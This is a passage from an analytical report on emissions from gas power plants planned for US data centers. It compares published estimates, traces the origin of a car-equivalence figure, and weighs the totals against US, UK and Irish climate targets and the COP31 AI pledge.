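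Attitudes may be shifting toward permanent use. Microgrid Knowledge's *For Data Centers, On-Site Power Increasingly Ticks the Right Boxes* reports a survey in which respondents expected a third of data centers to run entirely on on-site power by 2030, up from 1% in an April 2024 survey. Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells to data centers, ran the survey, so the figure is better evidence of what the industry is talking about than of what it will do. In the podcast *Gas Is Letting Data Centers Grow Beyond the Grid*, BloombergNEF analysts discuss whether on-site gas will last or is only the fastest way around today's shortage.

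### Cumulative emissions

The next table multiplies the annual totals by the number of years the plants might run. The middle column assumes five years of normal use, then 20 years as backup running the equivalent of 200 hours a year at full power. BloombergNEF's average equals about 4,000 full-power hours a year if the emission factor is 0.52 tonnes per MWh, so 20 years of backup would emit about as much as one year of normal use.

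| Plants that run | 5-year bridge (billion tonnes CO2e) | 5 years, then 20 as backup | 25 years of normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.7 GW operating or under construction | 0.22 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| 48 GW needed by 2035 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 165 GW announced | 1.7 | 2.1 | 8.6 |

If developers build only 48 GW and run it for 25 years, the plants will emit more than all 165 GW would in five years. Judging the pipeline's effect on the climate therefore requires a forecast of how long the plants will run as well as how many will open.

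Plants built as a bridge until the grid connection arrives may run for more than five years. Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for a connection in northern Virginia, and elsewhere they can reach a decade. Each additional year of normal use by 48 GW of plants adds another 100 million tonnes of emissions. However, plants expected to run for 25 years may close sooner, because that is a long time for a data center to operate. Rabobank warns developers against tying a plant with a 30-year life to demand that may not last as long. If AI companies need fewer data centers or more efficient ones in the 2040s, some of the plants will close along with the data centers they supply.

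These totals do not subtract the emissions the data centers would have caused by using grid power instead. If the 48 GW ran for 25 years and the grid could have connected the data centers after five, about 1.4 billion of the 2.5 billion tonnes would be additional to grid emissions. This is all 0.5 billion tonnes from the first five years plus, using BloombergNEF's averages, 0.9 billion from the other 20. The additional share would be higher if the grid keeps getting cleaner, since a plant that opens in 2035 and runs for 25 years would burn gas until 2060.

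## Other estimates, and the comparison with 72.8 million cars

In 2026, journalists and campaign groups made their own estimates of data center emissions, ranging from about 100 million to about 600 million tonnes a year. BloombergNEF's estimate of 345 million is near the middle. The estimates differ mostly because the groups counted different projects and made different assumptions about how many hours a year the plants would run.

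### The estimates side by side

The highest published total for on-site plants comes from the Environmental Integrity Project, a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter enforcement of pollution laws. In *The Power Behind AI*, Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues (2026) counted 74 planned gas plants with 143 GW of capacity and found that they could emit 662 million US short tons of CO2-equivalent a year, or 601 million metric tonnes. Enerdata's *Research identifies 74 US gas-fired projects* gives the figure as 662 million metric tonnes, which overstates the estimate by 61 million.

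WIRED magazine added up the emissions in permits for 11 data center campuses and reached 129 million tons a year. If it used short tons, as US air permits do, that is 117 million tonnes.

Two more estimates followed in August. The Financial Times put emissions from the 60 biggest data centers under construction at 101.5 million tonnes, as Werner (2026) reported in *Analysis Shows All Those Data Centers Under Construction*. The news agency AFP used Cleanview's list of about 60 planned data centers with 97 GW of their own generation. Its article, published by Hürriyet Daily News as *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*, gives more than 200 million tonnes a year, even with "very conservative assumptions".

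In October the Sierra Club, an environmental group, estimated that new data centers could raise US power sector emissions by 42% by 2030. *US AI data centers could match Mexico's total CO2 output by 2030* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers the same estimate.

The table converts short tons to metric tonnes and includes the Bloomberg News estimate from August.

| Estimate | What it covers | Assumed running time | Million tonnes a year | Million tonnes per GW |
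|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | 11 campuses | Permit limits | 117–129 | not given |
| Bird and colleagues | 74 on-site plants, 143 GW | Permit limits or nonstop | 601 | 4.2 |
| Financial Times | 60 data centers under construction | not given | 101.5 | not given |
| AFP | About 60 data centers, 97 GW on site | "Very conservative" | over 200 | 2.1 |
| Bloomberg News | 99 on-site plants, 126 GW | 60% of capacity | 318 | 2.5 |
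| Sierra Club | New US data centers by 2030 | not given | 42% rise in power sector | not given |
| BloombergNEF | All announced US on-site plants, 165 GW | not given | 345 | 2.1 |

The totals can't be added together because many of the same projects are on several of the lists.

AFP's rate per gigawatt is almost the same as BloombergNEF's. If AFP was right to call its assumptions very conservative, BloombergNEF's average is also somewhat low for plants that get built.

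### Which projects and which electricity

The Financial Times and the Sierra Club estimated emissions from data centers, while most of the other estimates covered on-site power plants. A data center's emissions can include those from grid electricity, so these two estimates have a broader scope than BloombergNEF's.

The Financial Times total is lower mainly because it covers only data centers under construction. Even so, it is more than twice the 43 million tonnes obtained by applying BloombergNEF's average to the 20.7 GW of on-site gas operating or under construction in autumn 2026. The newspaper probably included grid power, or assumed that on-site plants would run nearly all the time.

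The Sierra Club's 42% is harder to convert into tonnes. Applied to the power sector's 2025 emissions, it would be about 620 million tonnes of CO2, but Mexico emits only about 500 million a year. The group may have measured the increase from a different baseline. Its 2030 date also looks early, since Udinmwen reports that the backlog for new gas turbines stretches to 2032. However, engines and existing power plants could supply some of the growth sooner.

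A Harvard-led study of existing data centers gives a sense of scale for these totals. It covered 403 US hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that mostly serve cloud and internet companies, and found that they emitted 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 in a year (Downing, 2026, *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*). The sites used 82 terawatt-hours (TWh), not the 82 terawatts in Downing's headline, and gas and coal supplied 54% of the power. The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026) notes that the data come from before the AI boom was fully under way.

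BloombergNEF's emissions total for the planned on-site plants is 13 times that of the 403 existing sites, mostly because the planned plants would generate more electricity. If they generate about 663 TWh a year, as their likely equipment implies, they would supply eight times as much electricity as the existing sites used and emit about 0.52 tonnes per MWh, compared with 0.31 for those sites.

Even the groups that count only on-site plants report very different totals. Bird and colleagues had counted 143 GW by the end of April, more than the 124 GW that BloombergNEF reported in July. Global Energy Monitor counted 189 GW for the first half of the year, according to an Axios article quoted in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*. At BloombergNEF's average of 2.1 million tonnes per gigawatt, Cleanview's 97 GW would emit about 200 million tonnes and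 Global Energy Monitor's 189 GW about 395 million, almost twice as much.

Bird and colleagues' list is long partly because they combined news articles and company announcements with data from other trackers, including Cleanview and Global Energy Monitor. They also counted any plant of at least 100 MW that would send some of its power directly to a data center, even if its owner planned to sell the surplus to the grid later. They left out projects where the direct link to a data center was unclear.

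The trackers also give different figures for individual projects. Some of the differences arise because one tracker counts a campus's full planned capacity while another counts only the part that has equipment or a permit.

| Project | Bird and colleagues (GW) | Another figure (GW) | What the other figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Matador, Texas | 11.3 | 5.1 | Gas generation, according to Greenpeace |
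| Monarch, West Virginia | 8.2 | 2 | Engines ordered, according to Cleanview |
| Nexus Hubbard, Texas | 7.2 | 5.2 | Air permit application, according to Holbrook and colleagues |
| Joule, Utah | 1.5 | 4 | Engines ordered, according to Cleanview |

Joule shows that a long list can also undercount. But the large projects affect the total much more. The ten plants with the highest potential emissions account for 52% of the 601 million tonnes, and one of them, Project Matador, is stalled.

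### Permit limits and expected emissions

In the United States, a developer needs a Clean Air Act construction permit before building a large gas plant. The permit documents include the plant's "potential to emit", the pollution it would release in a year if it ran at its maximum allowed output with the required pollution controls. For a plant with no limit on its hours, that means running at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year.

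For the Environmental Integrity Project's estimate, Bird and colleagues generally took a plant's emissions from its permit documents where these existed. For other plants, they multiplied capacity by 8,760 hours and an emission factor. They assumed simple-cycle turbines, the most common choice in recent permits, unless the developer had announced something else. *US data center power plants' emissions could rival Australia's, report says* (Wittenberg, 2026) describes the estimate as the product of computer models, but the calculation was much simpler.

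The emission factors do not explain why the estimate is so high. The estimate uses 0.60 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per MWh for simple-cycle turbines, close to the 0.58 tonnes of CO2 implied by EIA's heat rates. Its factor for engines, 0.44, is probably too low, since EIA's heat rates give 0.47 for CO2 alone. Neither total includes leaks from the pipelines and processing plants that would supply the gas.

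Assuming that the plants run nonstop has a much larger effect. BloombergNEF's 165 GW would emit 693 million tonnes a year at the rate Bird and colleagues found, 4.2 million tonnes per gigawatt. If the plants produced half as much electricity, emissions would fall to about 346 million tonnes, almost exactly BloombergNEF's total. The two estimates could therefore use the same emissions per unit of electricity and differ only in how much the plants run, though this doesn't prove that BloombergNEF assumed a capacity factor of 50%.

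Permits for individual plants vary more than the averages suggest. The next table uses the capacity and emissions that Bird and colleagues list for five plants in Texas and Mississippi, with emissions converted to metric tonnes. It also includes the two west Texas plants for Amazon and Microsoft that Day and Chediak describe.

| Plant | Capacity (GW) | Potential emissions (million tonnes a year) | Million tonnes per GW |
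|---|---|---|---|
| NRG Tolar, Texas | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Nexus Hubbard, Texas | 7.2 | 20.6 | 2.9 |
| Project Matador, Texas | 11.3 | 36.6 | 3.2 |
| GW Ranch, Texas | 7.7 | 30.1 | 3.9 |
| Amazon and Microsoft plants together | just over 10 | up to 45 | up to 4.5 |
| xAI Southaven, Mississippi | 1.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

GW Ranch is probably the Amazon plant, since both are in Pecos County and AFP gives the Amazon plant's capacity as 7.5 GW. The rate at xAI's Southaven plant is about 89% of the rate given by Bird and colleagues' factor for simple-cycle turbines running nonstop.

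Tolar's listed emissions per gigawatt, by contrast, are below BloombergNEF's average and too low even for a combined-cycle plant running all year. The figure must be based on fewer running hours or exclude some of the capacity. Permit totals aren't always based on nonstop operation, so analysts need to check each permit before scaling down its total.

Projects with final permits account for 121 million of the 601 million tonnes. About 350 million, or 58%, comes from projects whose developers had not applied for permits by the end of April. The estimate assumes by default that these projects will run simple-cycle turbines nonstop, which gives 5.3 million tonnes per gigawatt, higher than the rate for any plant in the table. Some of these developers will probably choose more efficient machines or install spare generators, so this part of the estimate is likely to fall as they apply for permits.

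Permits can also understate what a site will eventually emit. Bird and colleagues describe developers who seek a separate permit for each phase of construction, so that each phase looks like a small source of pollution and faces weaker rules. A total based only on the permits issued so far leaves out the later phases. They also warn that some plants exceed their permit limits.

Across a whole list of plants, though, actual emissions should be well below the permit total, because some generators are spares and demand is uneven. The Environmental Integrity Project's 601 million tonnes is a reasonable estimate of what its 143 GW could emit if the plants ran as much as their permits and equipment allowed. BloombergNEF's lower rate is a better guide to what they would emit in an ordinary year.

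### Where 72.8 million cars comes from

One comparison in circulation equates BloombergNEF's 345 million tonnes with the annual emissions of 72.8 million cars, but its origin is unclear. BloombergNEF gives the total at the front of its report without mentioning cars, and compares the plants with the US power sector.

Dividing 345 million tonnes by 72.8 million cars gives 4.74 tonnes per car. Three of the other estimates also include car comparisons, and all three work out to fewer tonnes per car.

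| Estimate | Million tonnes a year | Million cars | Tonnes per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues | 601 | 140 | 4.29 |
| AFP | over 200 | over 46 | about 4.3 |
| Financial Times | 101.5 | 24 | 4.2 |
| BloombergNEF's total, as 72.8 million cars | 345 | 72.8 | 4.74 |

The first three figures all fit a factor of 4.29 tonnes per car, allowing for rounding. This factor probably comes from EPA's online calculator, the usual source for such comparisons in the United States. At that rate, BloombergNEF's total equals the emissions of about 80 million cars.

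Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8.9 kg of CO2. A car that travels 11,000 miles a year at 23 miles per gallon burns 478 gallons and emits about 4.3 tonnes. It would have to travel about 12,300 miles to emit the 4.74 tonnes that the comparison assumes. That is an ordinary distance, so 72.8 million cars is a plausible figure, although it doesn't match the other comparisons.

A mix-up of units could explain the difference. If someone entered the 345 million as short tons, a calculator would convert it to 313 million metric tonnes, which equals 73 million cars at 4.29 tonnes each. An outdated emissions factor is just as plausible. EPA's figure has fallen as cars have become more efficient, and about a decade ago it was around 4.7 tonnes, which also gives about 73 million. EPA has also long used a round figure of 4.6 tonnes for a typical passenger vehicle, which would give 75 million.

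The United States has roughly 280 million registered vehicles, so 72.8 million is about 26% of them and 80 million about 29%. Whichever factor is right, if developers built and ran every announced plant, the emissions would be similar to those from increasing the number of vehicles on American roads by more than a quarter.

### What the car comparison leaves out

The choice between 72.8 and 80 million cars changes the result by only 10%. The choice of which plant emissions to include matters much more. The table uses 4.29 tonnes per car.

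| Emissions compared | Million tonnes a year | Million cars |
|---|---|---|
| All announced US plants, gross | 345 | 80 |
| All announced US plants, additional to grid power | 152 | 35 |
| 30% of announced US capacity, gross | 104 | 24 |
| Plants operating or under construction, gross | 43 | 10 |

By BloombergNEF's calculation, more than half of the 80 million cars disappear if the grid could supply the same data centers.

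The 30% in the third row is the share of proposed US gas plants that have historically reached commercial operation, according to Cleanview founder Thomas, cited by Axios. Data center developers may complete a larger share because they have more money and more urgent reasons to build than a typical power company, though many are new to the power business. If they built 30% of the capacity and the grid would otherwise have supplied the power, the additional emissions would equal those of only about 11 million cars.

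The figure for cars counts only tailpipe emissions, not those from extracting and refining the oil. BloombergNEF's total may similarly leave out methane that leaks before the gas reaches the plant. If oil production and refining add about a quarter to a car's emissions, each car accounts for 5.4 tonnes. Adding upstream leaks and engine slip at Hausfather's rates would raise the plants' total, measured over 100 years, to about 465 million tonnes, equal to roughly 87 million cars. The two omissions nearly cancel out over 100 years, but they wouldn't over 20 years, because methane makes up much more of the plants' climate impact than of a car's.

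The comparison with cars also covers only one year of emissions, so a plant that closes after five years counts as the same number of cars as one that runs for 25 years with the same annual emissions.

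## What the emissions would mean for national climate targets

A national climate target limits what a country may emit in a given year, so comparing the gas plants' emissions with the target shows how much of that limit they would use. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, most rich countries set their targets as a percentage cut from their emissions in an earlier year, called the base year.

The two most recent US pledges are relative to 2005 emissions. In 2021 the Biden administration promised a cut of 50 to 52% by 2030, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In December 2024, a month before leaving office, it promised a cut of 61 to 66% by 2035, according to World Resources Institute's *Biden Administration Announces 2035 Emissions Reduction Target* (2024). The United States has since left the Paris Agreement, but these pledges are still the best national benchmarks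 available.

### From a percentage to a yearly allowance

Turning a pledge into tonnes takes one multiplication:

allowance = base-year emissions × (1 − promised cut)

US net emissions in 2005, after subtracting the CO2 that forests and other land absorb, were roughly 6.6 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Climate Action Tracker confirms that the 2035 pledge covers net emissions from the whole economy. A 50% cut from the 2005 level would leave 3.3 billion tonnes for 2030, and a 52% cut about 3.17 billion. The 2035 pledge would leave between 2.24 and 2.57 billion tonnes.

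The 2005 figure changes slightly between inventories because compilers revise earlier years as their methods improve. More recent data provide a check. Desai, Camobreco and colleagues (2026), in *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, put net emissions in 2024 at 5,299 million tonnes. Gaffney and King (2026), in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025*, estimate that emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025, to 18% below the 2005 level. Together these imply about 5,430 million tonnes for 2025 and 6,620 million for 2005, which agrees well with the usual 2005 figure.

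Neither source is official. The last inventory that EPA published in the normal way covers 2022, with net emissions of 5,489 million tonnes. EPA released its 2023 figures only after a freedom of information request, and it abandoned the inventory in 2025. The University of Maryland then compiled its own inventory (Desai and colleagues). The university published it on 15 April, the date when EPA used to publish (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*).

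### The plants' share of the US allowance

The table shows several estimates of the plants' yearly emissions as a share of each of the two allowances. The row with methane uses Hausfather's rates to add leaks and methane that passes through engines unburned, assuming that BloombergNEF left them out.

| Emissions compared | Million tonnes a year | Share of 2030 allowance | Share of 2035 allowance |
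|---|---|---|---|
| All announced US plants, gross | 345 | 10–11% | 13–15% |
| The same, with methane | 465 | 14–15% | 18–21% |
| All announced US plants, additional to grid power | 152 | 5% | 6–7% |
| 75 GW with binding equipment orders, gross | 157 | 5% | 6–7% |
| 48 GW needed by 2035, gross | 100 | 3% | 4% |
| 20.7 GW operating or under construction, gross | 43 | 1% | 2% |

The emissions take up a larger share of the allowance in 2035 because the allowance shrinks while an off-grid gas plant emits about the same amount every year. A plant whose emissions seem to fit within one target can leave less room for other emissions under the next.

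The fairer comparison for the full pipeline is 2035, because developers can't finish 165 GW by 2030 and BloombergNEF's figure of 345 million tonnes is for 2035. The 2030 column is more useful for the bottom rows, whose plants already exist or could plausibly be running by then.

Gross emissions are the right figure for calculating the share of the allowance, because a national total includes every tonne that plants in the country release. If the grid supplied the same data centers instead, it would emit 193 million tonnes, which would still use up 7 to 9% of the 2035 allowance.

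The shares also depend on how much forests absorb. US land absorbed 907 million tonnes more than it released in 2024, according to Desai and colleagues. If that continued, all other sources could together emit about 3,150 to 3,480 million tonnes in 2035 and the country would still meet its net target. The 345 million tonnes would then be 10 to 11% of the emissions allowed. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but this lower share depends on forests absorbing as much as they do now, and fires and drought could reduce that.

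### How far the US already is from its targets

The United States was very unlikely to meet either its 2030 or its 2035 target even without the gas plants. Starting from 2025, it would have to cut emissions by about 10% a year to reach the 2030 target, or by 7 to 8% a year to reach the 2035 target. Gaffney and King estimate that emissions have fallen by an average of about 1% a year since their 2007 peak. They fell by roughly 10% in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, and meeting the 2030 target would require a similar drop every year for five years.

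Rhodium Group, where Gaffney and King work, projects that under current policy US emissions in 2035 will be 26 to 35% below the 2005 level. Emissions would then be 4.29 to 4.88 billion tonnes, which is 1.7 to 2.6 billion tonnes above the 2035 target. The gross emissions of the whole pipeline equal 13 to 20% of that gap. Adding them to the projection would count some of them twice, because any forecast of US power demand already includes some data center growth.

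Changes in federal policy have had a larger effect on the outlook. A year earlier, Rhodium had projected a cut of 38 to 56% by 2035. The newer projection is 12 percentage points lower at one end of the range and 21 at the other. This adds about 0.8 to 1.4 billion tonnes a year, two to four times what all 165 GW of gas plants would emit. Gaffney and King attribute most of the difference to Congress's changes to energy tax credits and the Trump administration's repeal of climate regulations.

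The plants look more important when compared with the power sector alone, which has delivered most of the country's emissions cuts so far. CO2 from electricity generation fell from 2,400 million tonnes in 2005 to 1,421 million in 2024, according to the inventory's detailed tables, which the university's Center for Global Sustainability publishes. That 979-million-tonne drop equals about three-quarters of the fall in the country's net emissions over that period. Building and running the whole pipeline would undo 35% of the power sector's drop. The 152 million tonnes of additional emissions would undo 16%, and the 48 GW that BloombergNEF thinks the country may need would undo 10%.

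Power sector emissions were already rising before most of the plants were built. They rose by 3.8%, or 55 million tonnes, in 2025, mainly because higher gas prices and growing demand led utilities to burn more coal. Emissions had also risen in 2024, making this the first two-year increase since 2012–2013, according to Gaffney and King.

### The legal position at the end of 2026

No international commitment currently obliges the United States to pursue either target. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2025). Until then, the agreement required the country to submit a pledge and take measures aimed at meeting it, but set no penalty for falling short.

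The United States is also leaving the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which countries negotiated the Paris Agreement. It remains a member until 27 February 2027, the withdrawal date given in the United Nations' notice, *United States of America* (2026). Only UNFCCC members can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. The country's absence from the agreement could therefore last longer than it did the first time, when President Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that a country that leaves the convention is also considered to have left its protocols.

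Domestic law does little to fill the gap. EPA's regulation of greenhouse gases rested largely on its 2009 endangerment finding, a formal conclusion that these gases threaten public health and welfare. EPA repealed the finding in February 2026, according to ALL4's *2025 Annual U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory*. The finding concerned vehicles, but EPA had drawn on the same science for its power plant rules.

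The strictest of those rules, from 2024, would have required new gas turbines that run much of the time to capture 90% of their CO2 from 2032. The Trump administration moved to repeal it in June 2025. Even if left in place, the rule would have missed much of the planned capacity. It applied only to units able to sell power to the public grid, which excluded turbines with no grid connection, and it didn't cover reciprocating engines.

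Gaffney and King report that the administration has also moved to end EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, under which large facilities report their emissions each year. Losing this data could matter nearly as much as losing the rules, because analysts would have to estimate each on-site plant's emissions from state permit records, fuel data and satellites.

### State targets

Now that the federal government has withdrawn, the pledges serve mainly as a reference point for others. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, called the 2035 target an important marker for states, cities and future administrations. Climate Action Tracker argues that states now have to slow the effects of the federal rollback.

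Most of the planned gas capacity is in states that are unlikely to do so. Texas, which has more than a third of the plants on BloombergNEF's August list, has no binding limit on statewide emissions. Nor do Utah, West Virginia and Wyoming, where developers plan the Joule, Monarch and Jade campuses.

A state's binding climate law may not cover an off-grid gas plant. Virginia's Clean Economy Act of 2020, for example, requires the state's largest utility, Dominion, to supply carbon-free electricity by 2045. That requirement applies to the utility, so a data center that leaves the grid and burns gas in its own turbines can avoid the main climate rule that would have applied to its electricity.

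New Mexico has the same problem on a larger scale. A 2019 executive order, which a later governor can withdraw, set a goal of cutting the state's emissions to 45% below the 2005 level by 2030. A law from the same year requires investor-owned utilities to be carbon-free by 2045, but it is aimed at utilities rather than data centers that generate their own power.

At BloombergNEF's average rate, the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned for Project Jupiter would emit about 5 million tonnes a year. If they ran at 90% of capacity and emitted as much per megawatt-hour as a combined-cycle plant, the total would be 7.7 million. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, so the project would add 2.4 to 3.7 tonnes per person a year, compared with average US net emissions of about 16 tonnes. The state needs to cut its emissions nearly in half and would struggle to offset that increase.

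### The UK

BloombergNEF counts only 16 GW of planned on-site gas outside the United States. At the US average of 2.1 million tonnes per gigawatt, these plants would emit about 33 million tonnes a year, roughly as much as Denmark. Spread across the world, this is a small amount, but a few gigawatts in a medium-sized country with strict targets can use a noticeable share of the emissions those targets allow.

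In the UK, Parliament sets legally binding carbon budgets, which cap emissions over five-year periods. The budget for 2033 to 2037 is 965 million tonnes, or 193 million a year. The government's plan for meeting its 2035 target said AI growth was "not factored into" the emissions projections. Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, has said, however, that the modeling of overall electricity demand includes new data centers.

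The government's technology department published a separate estimate that 11.2 GW of AI data centers would emit at most 0.142 million tonnes in 2035. *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* (Gabbatiss, 2026), an analysis for the website Carbon Brief, showed in March that this estimate implies less than 2 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. The government's goal for the whole grid in 2030 is 50 grams. If the data centers ran at 90% of capacity on electricity that exactly met that goal, they would emit 4.4 million tonnes, about 31 times the department's maximum.

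Gabbatiss then calculated the emissions if gas supplied part of the power. The calculation is the same multiplication used for the US totals, with a capacity factor of 90% and 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, the rate of an efficient combined-cycle plant. One set of results uses the government's 11.2 GW. The other uses 21.8 GW, which is today's 1.8 GW plus 20 GW of new projects that have financial commitments, according to the energy regulator Ofgem. The table applies this method and compares the results with the yearly carbon budget.

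| UK case | Million tonnes of CO2 a year | Share of yearly carbon budget |
|---|---|---|
| Government maximum, 11.2 GW | 0.142 | 0.1% |
| 11.2 GW, 5% of power from gas | 2 | 1% |
| 11.2 GW, grid at 50 grams per kWh | 4.4 | 2% |
| 11.2 GW, all power from gas | 35 | 18% |
| 21.8 GW, all power from gas | about 70 | 36% |

The last two rows are upper bounds. Most UK data centers draw on the grid, which is already much cleaner than gas power, and Ofgem's 20 GW includes projects unrelated to AI. The second and third rows are enough to discredit the government's estimate, since emissions from even a small amount of gas power would exceed it. After Carbon Brief asked about the figures, the department deleted its assessment and said it was updating the modeling.

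UK data centers would most likely end up in the lower half of the table by burning gas on site. City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050* reports that more than 100 data center projects have asked for gas connections because of delays in connecting to the grid, and that some want gas as their main supply. The requests total more than 15 TWh of electricity a year. Generating that much in efficient gas plants would emit about 6 million tonnes, or 3% of the yearly budget, and engines and simple-cycle turbines would emit more. Julian Leslie of the National Energy System Operator, which plans the British grid, said the trend raised "an interesting question" about the country's clean power goals.

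### Ireland

Ireland requires developers of new data centers to match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. The regulator also wants new sites to provide generation or storage that it can call on when power is short, which favors gas plants.

How well this works depends on what the new wind and solar farms replace. A data center that draws 100 MW all year from an efficient gas plant uses 876,000 MWh and emits about 350,000 tonnes of CO2. Its developer has to add about 700,000 MWh of renewable power elsewhere. If all of that power replaced gas power on the Irish grid, it would avoid 280,000 tonnes of emissions, leaving a net increase of 70,000 tonnes.

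The saving will be smaller in practice because the matching is annual. A wind farm produces much of its power on windy nights, when the grid may already have more wind than it can use, while the gas plant burns fuel in every calm hour. As Ireland builds more wind power, each new farm will replace less gas.

Ireland's government has capped the electricity sector's emissions at 20 million tonnes from 2026 to 2030, an average of 4 million a year. One gigawatt of on-site gas power running at BloombergNEF's US average would emit more than half of that annual amount.

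Large gas plants in Ireland also need permits under the EU's emissions trading system, in which companies buy from a limited and shrinking supply. If a data center's owner buys more permits, other European companies have fewer. Ireland could therefore miss its national target because of on-site gas while emissions across the EU barely changed. The United States has no national cap of this kind, so nothing there would automatically offset the extra emissions.

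### The pledge at COP31

Governments first discussed the problem together on a significant scale at COP31, the UN climate talks in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. On 16 November, five days after BloombergNEF published its count, the Turkish hosts and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, launched a voluntary pledge on AI and the climate.

Signatories to COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* promise four kinds of action:

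1. Power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, for example by raising the share of zero- and low-emission energy and by connecting data centers to the grid in a way that meets demand cleanly.
2. Apply recognized environmental standards when developing or buying AI, and reuse or recycle hardware.
3. Support the measurement and reporting of AI's environmental effects.
4. Provide money, computing power and training so that developing countries can use AI for climate work.

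The first action is the most relevant to the on-site plants, and its support for grid connections matches BloombergNEF's main recommendation. But none of the four actions mentions gas power, and "low-emission" is undefined. Raising the share of clean energy also doesn't guarantee lower emissions. A company that goes from 40% clean power to 45% while doubling its electricity use keeps the promise but uses 83% more fossil power.

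Governments can also tick further commitments in an annex. The one most relevant to gas plants is to "progressively require" AI operations to run on zero- and low-emission energy. Another is to publish an inventory of the energy use and emissions of computing and telecommunications, adding AI over time. Even for these commitments, a government only indicates its interest and chooses its own pace.

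The pledge has no legal force. Its text describes the objectives as "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and rules out any new obligations. ITU (2026) announced that signatories were committing to "measurable actions", but the four actions contain no quantities or deadlines to measure them against. Signatories are supposed to review progress together at the annual climate talks from COP32 in late 2027 until 2030. World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) had already identified accountability as the test of the pledge before Türkiye released the text in October.

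At its launch, the COP31 AI pledge drew little support from the large countries and technology companies whose backing mattered most. bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) counted 90 endorsements. Nine came from countries, of which South Korea was the only large one. The Chinese company Alibaba was the only big technology firm to sign, and the remaining endorsements came from smaller companies, think tanks and campaign groups. allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026), a UN News story from the same day, gives 80 endorsements and 271 commitments, or about three per signatory.

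The United States did not attend the talks, and none of the big US technology companies had signed the pledge. About 91% of the on-site gas capacity that BloombergNEF counts is in the United States, whose government has made no promise under the pledge. The pledge stays open for signature until COP32, and US companies can join without their government.

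## How experts, companies and commentators responded

BloombergNEF's November report seems to have drawn few direct responses in its first weeks. EconoTimes covered it on the day it came out and stressed that the 181 GW was not a forecast. The fullest response was a 24 November article in MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America summarized. The article used BloombergNEF's emissions estimates and quoted two energy experts. Musfika Mishi of BloombergNEF warned of "fossil fuel lock-in", and Matthias Fripp, director of global policy research at Energy Innovation, warned that the plants could raise gas prices for American households.

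Most other commentators discussed on-site gas in general, and many wrote earlier in 2026. They mainly disagree about what could replace the gas plants and whether it could be available soon enough.

### The case for on-site gas

The main argument for on-site gas is that it lets data centers open sooner. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn as much as $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, or $0.8–1 billion a month. Rabobank puts the extra cost of on-site power over grid power at no more than about $75 per MWh, or around $660 million a year for a 1 GW site running constantly. A site that opens a month earlier can therefore earn more in that month than it pays extra for a year of on-site power.

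A carbon price would probably not change the decision either. At $50 a tonne, a 1 GW site running on simple-cycle turbines would pay about $255 million a year, or eight or nine days' revenue. Profit is lower than revenue, partly because the chips are expensive, but developers who expect to earn this much will be hard to deter with higher electricity costs.

The research firm SemiAnalysis admires how some companies have got around delays. It credits xAI with choosing sites near state borders to improve its chances of getting a permit early. When Tennessee couldn't issue a permit in time, xAI built its power plant in Mississippi. Critics see the same project as a way of avoiding pollution rules. *Bidding Against Bezos* (August 2026), a paper by the US campaign group Food & Water Watch, cites estimates that 35 unpermitted turbines in Memphis could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides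 a year, with public health costs of $160 million a year.

Supporters also argue that gas is more reliable than wind and solar. Latitude Media reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum have objected to the variability of renewables. Brendan Pierpont, Energy Innovation's director of electricity, replied that the administration's preference for fossil fuels was out of step with the market, since solar, wind and batteries made up about 90% of the capacity added to the US grid in 2025. That shows renewables are quick to build and attractive to investors, but it doesn't address their variability. Data centers also have to run on windless nights, so evidence about storage and backup would be a better reply.

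Some who accept the need for gas expect it to be temporary. Gerson, an expert quoted by ITPro, said "gas is filling a gap" but was not where the industry was heading in the long term. Gas will be temporary only if owners later turn the plants off, and the lock-in argument is a reason to doubt that they will.

Others defend data centers by arguing that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. In *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, an Associated Press article of 16 November, Borenstein and McDermott (2026) quote Caleb Max, president of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, who said fears about data centers' energy and water use "may be overblown". They also interviewed former US Vice President Al Gore, who cited economist Nicholas Stern's prediction that advanced AI would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 6 to 9% by 2030. World emissions are roughly 55 billion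 tonnes a year, so even a 6% cut would be almost ten times the 345 million tonnes from the US gas plants.

Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, said at the COP31 talks that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now". Stern's prediction is also a weak defense of on-site gas in particular, because any efficiency AI brings to factories and power grids would not depend on the fuel that powers the data center. Gore was less worried than others about AI's emissions but still considered it essential to run data centers on carbon-free energy.

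### Whether going off-grid protects other customers

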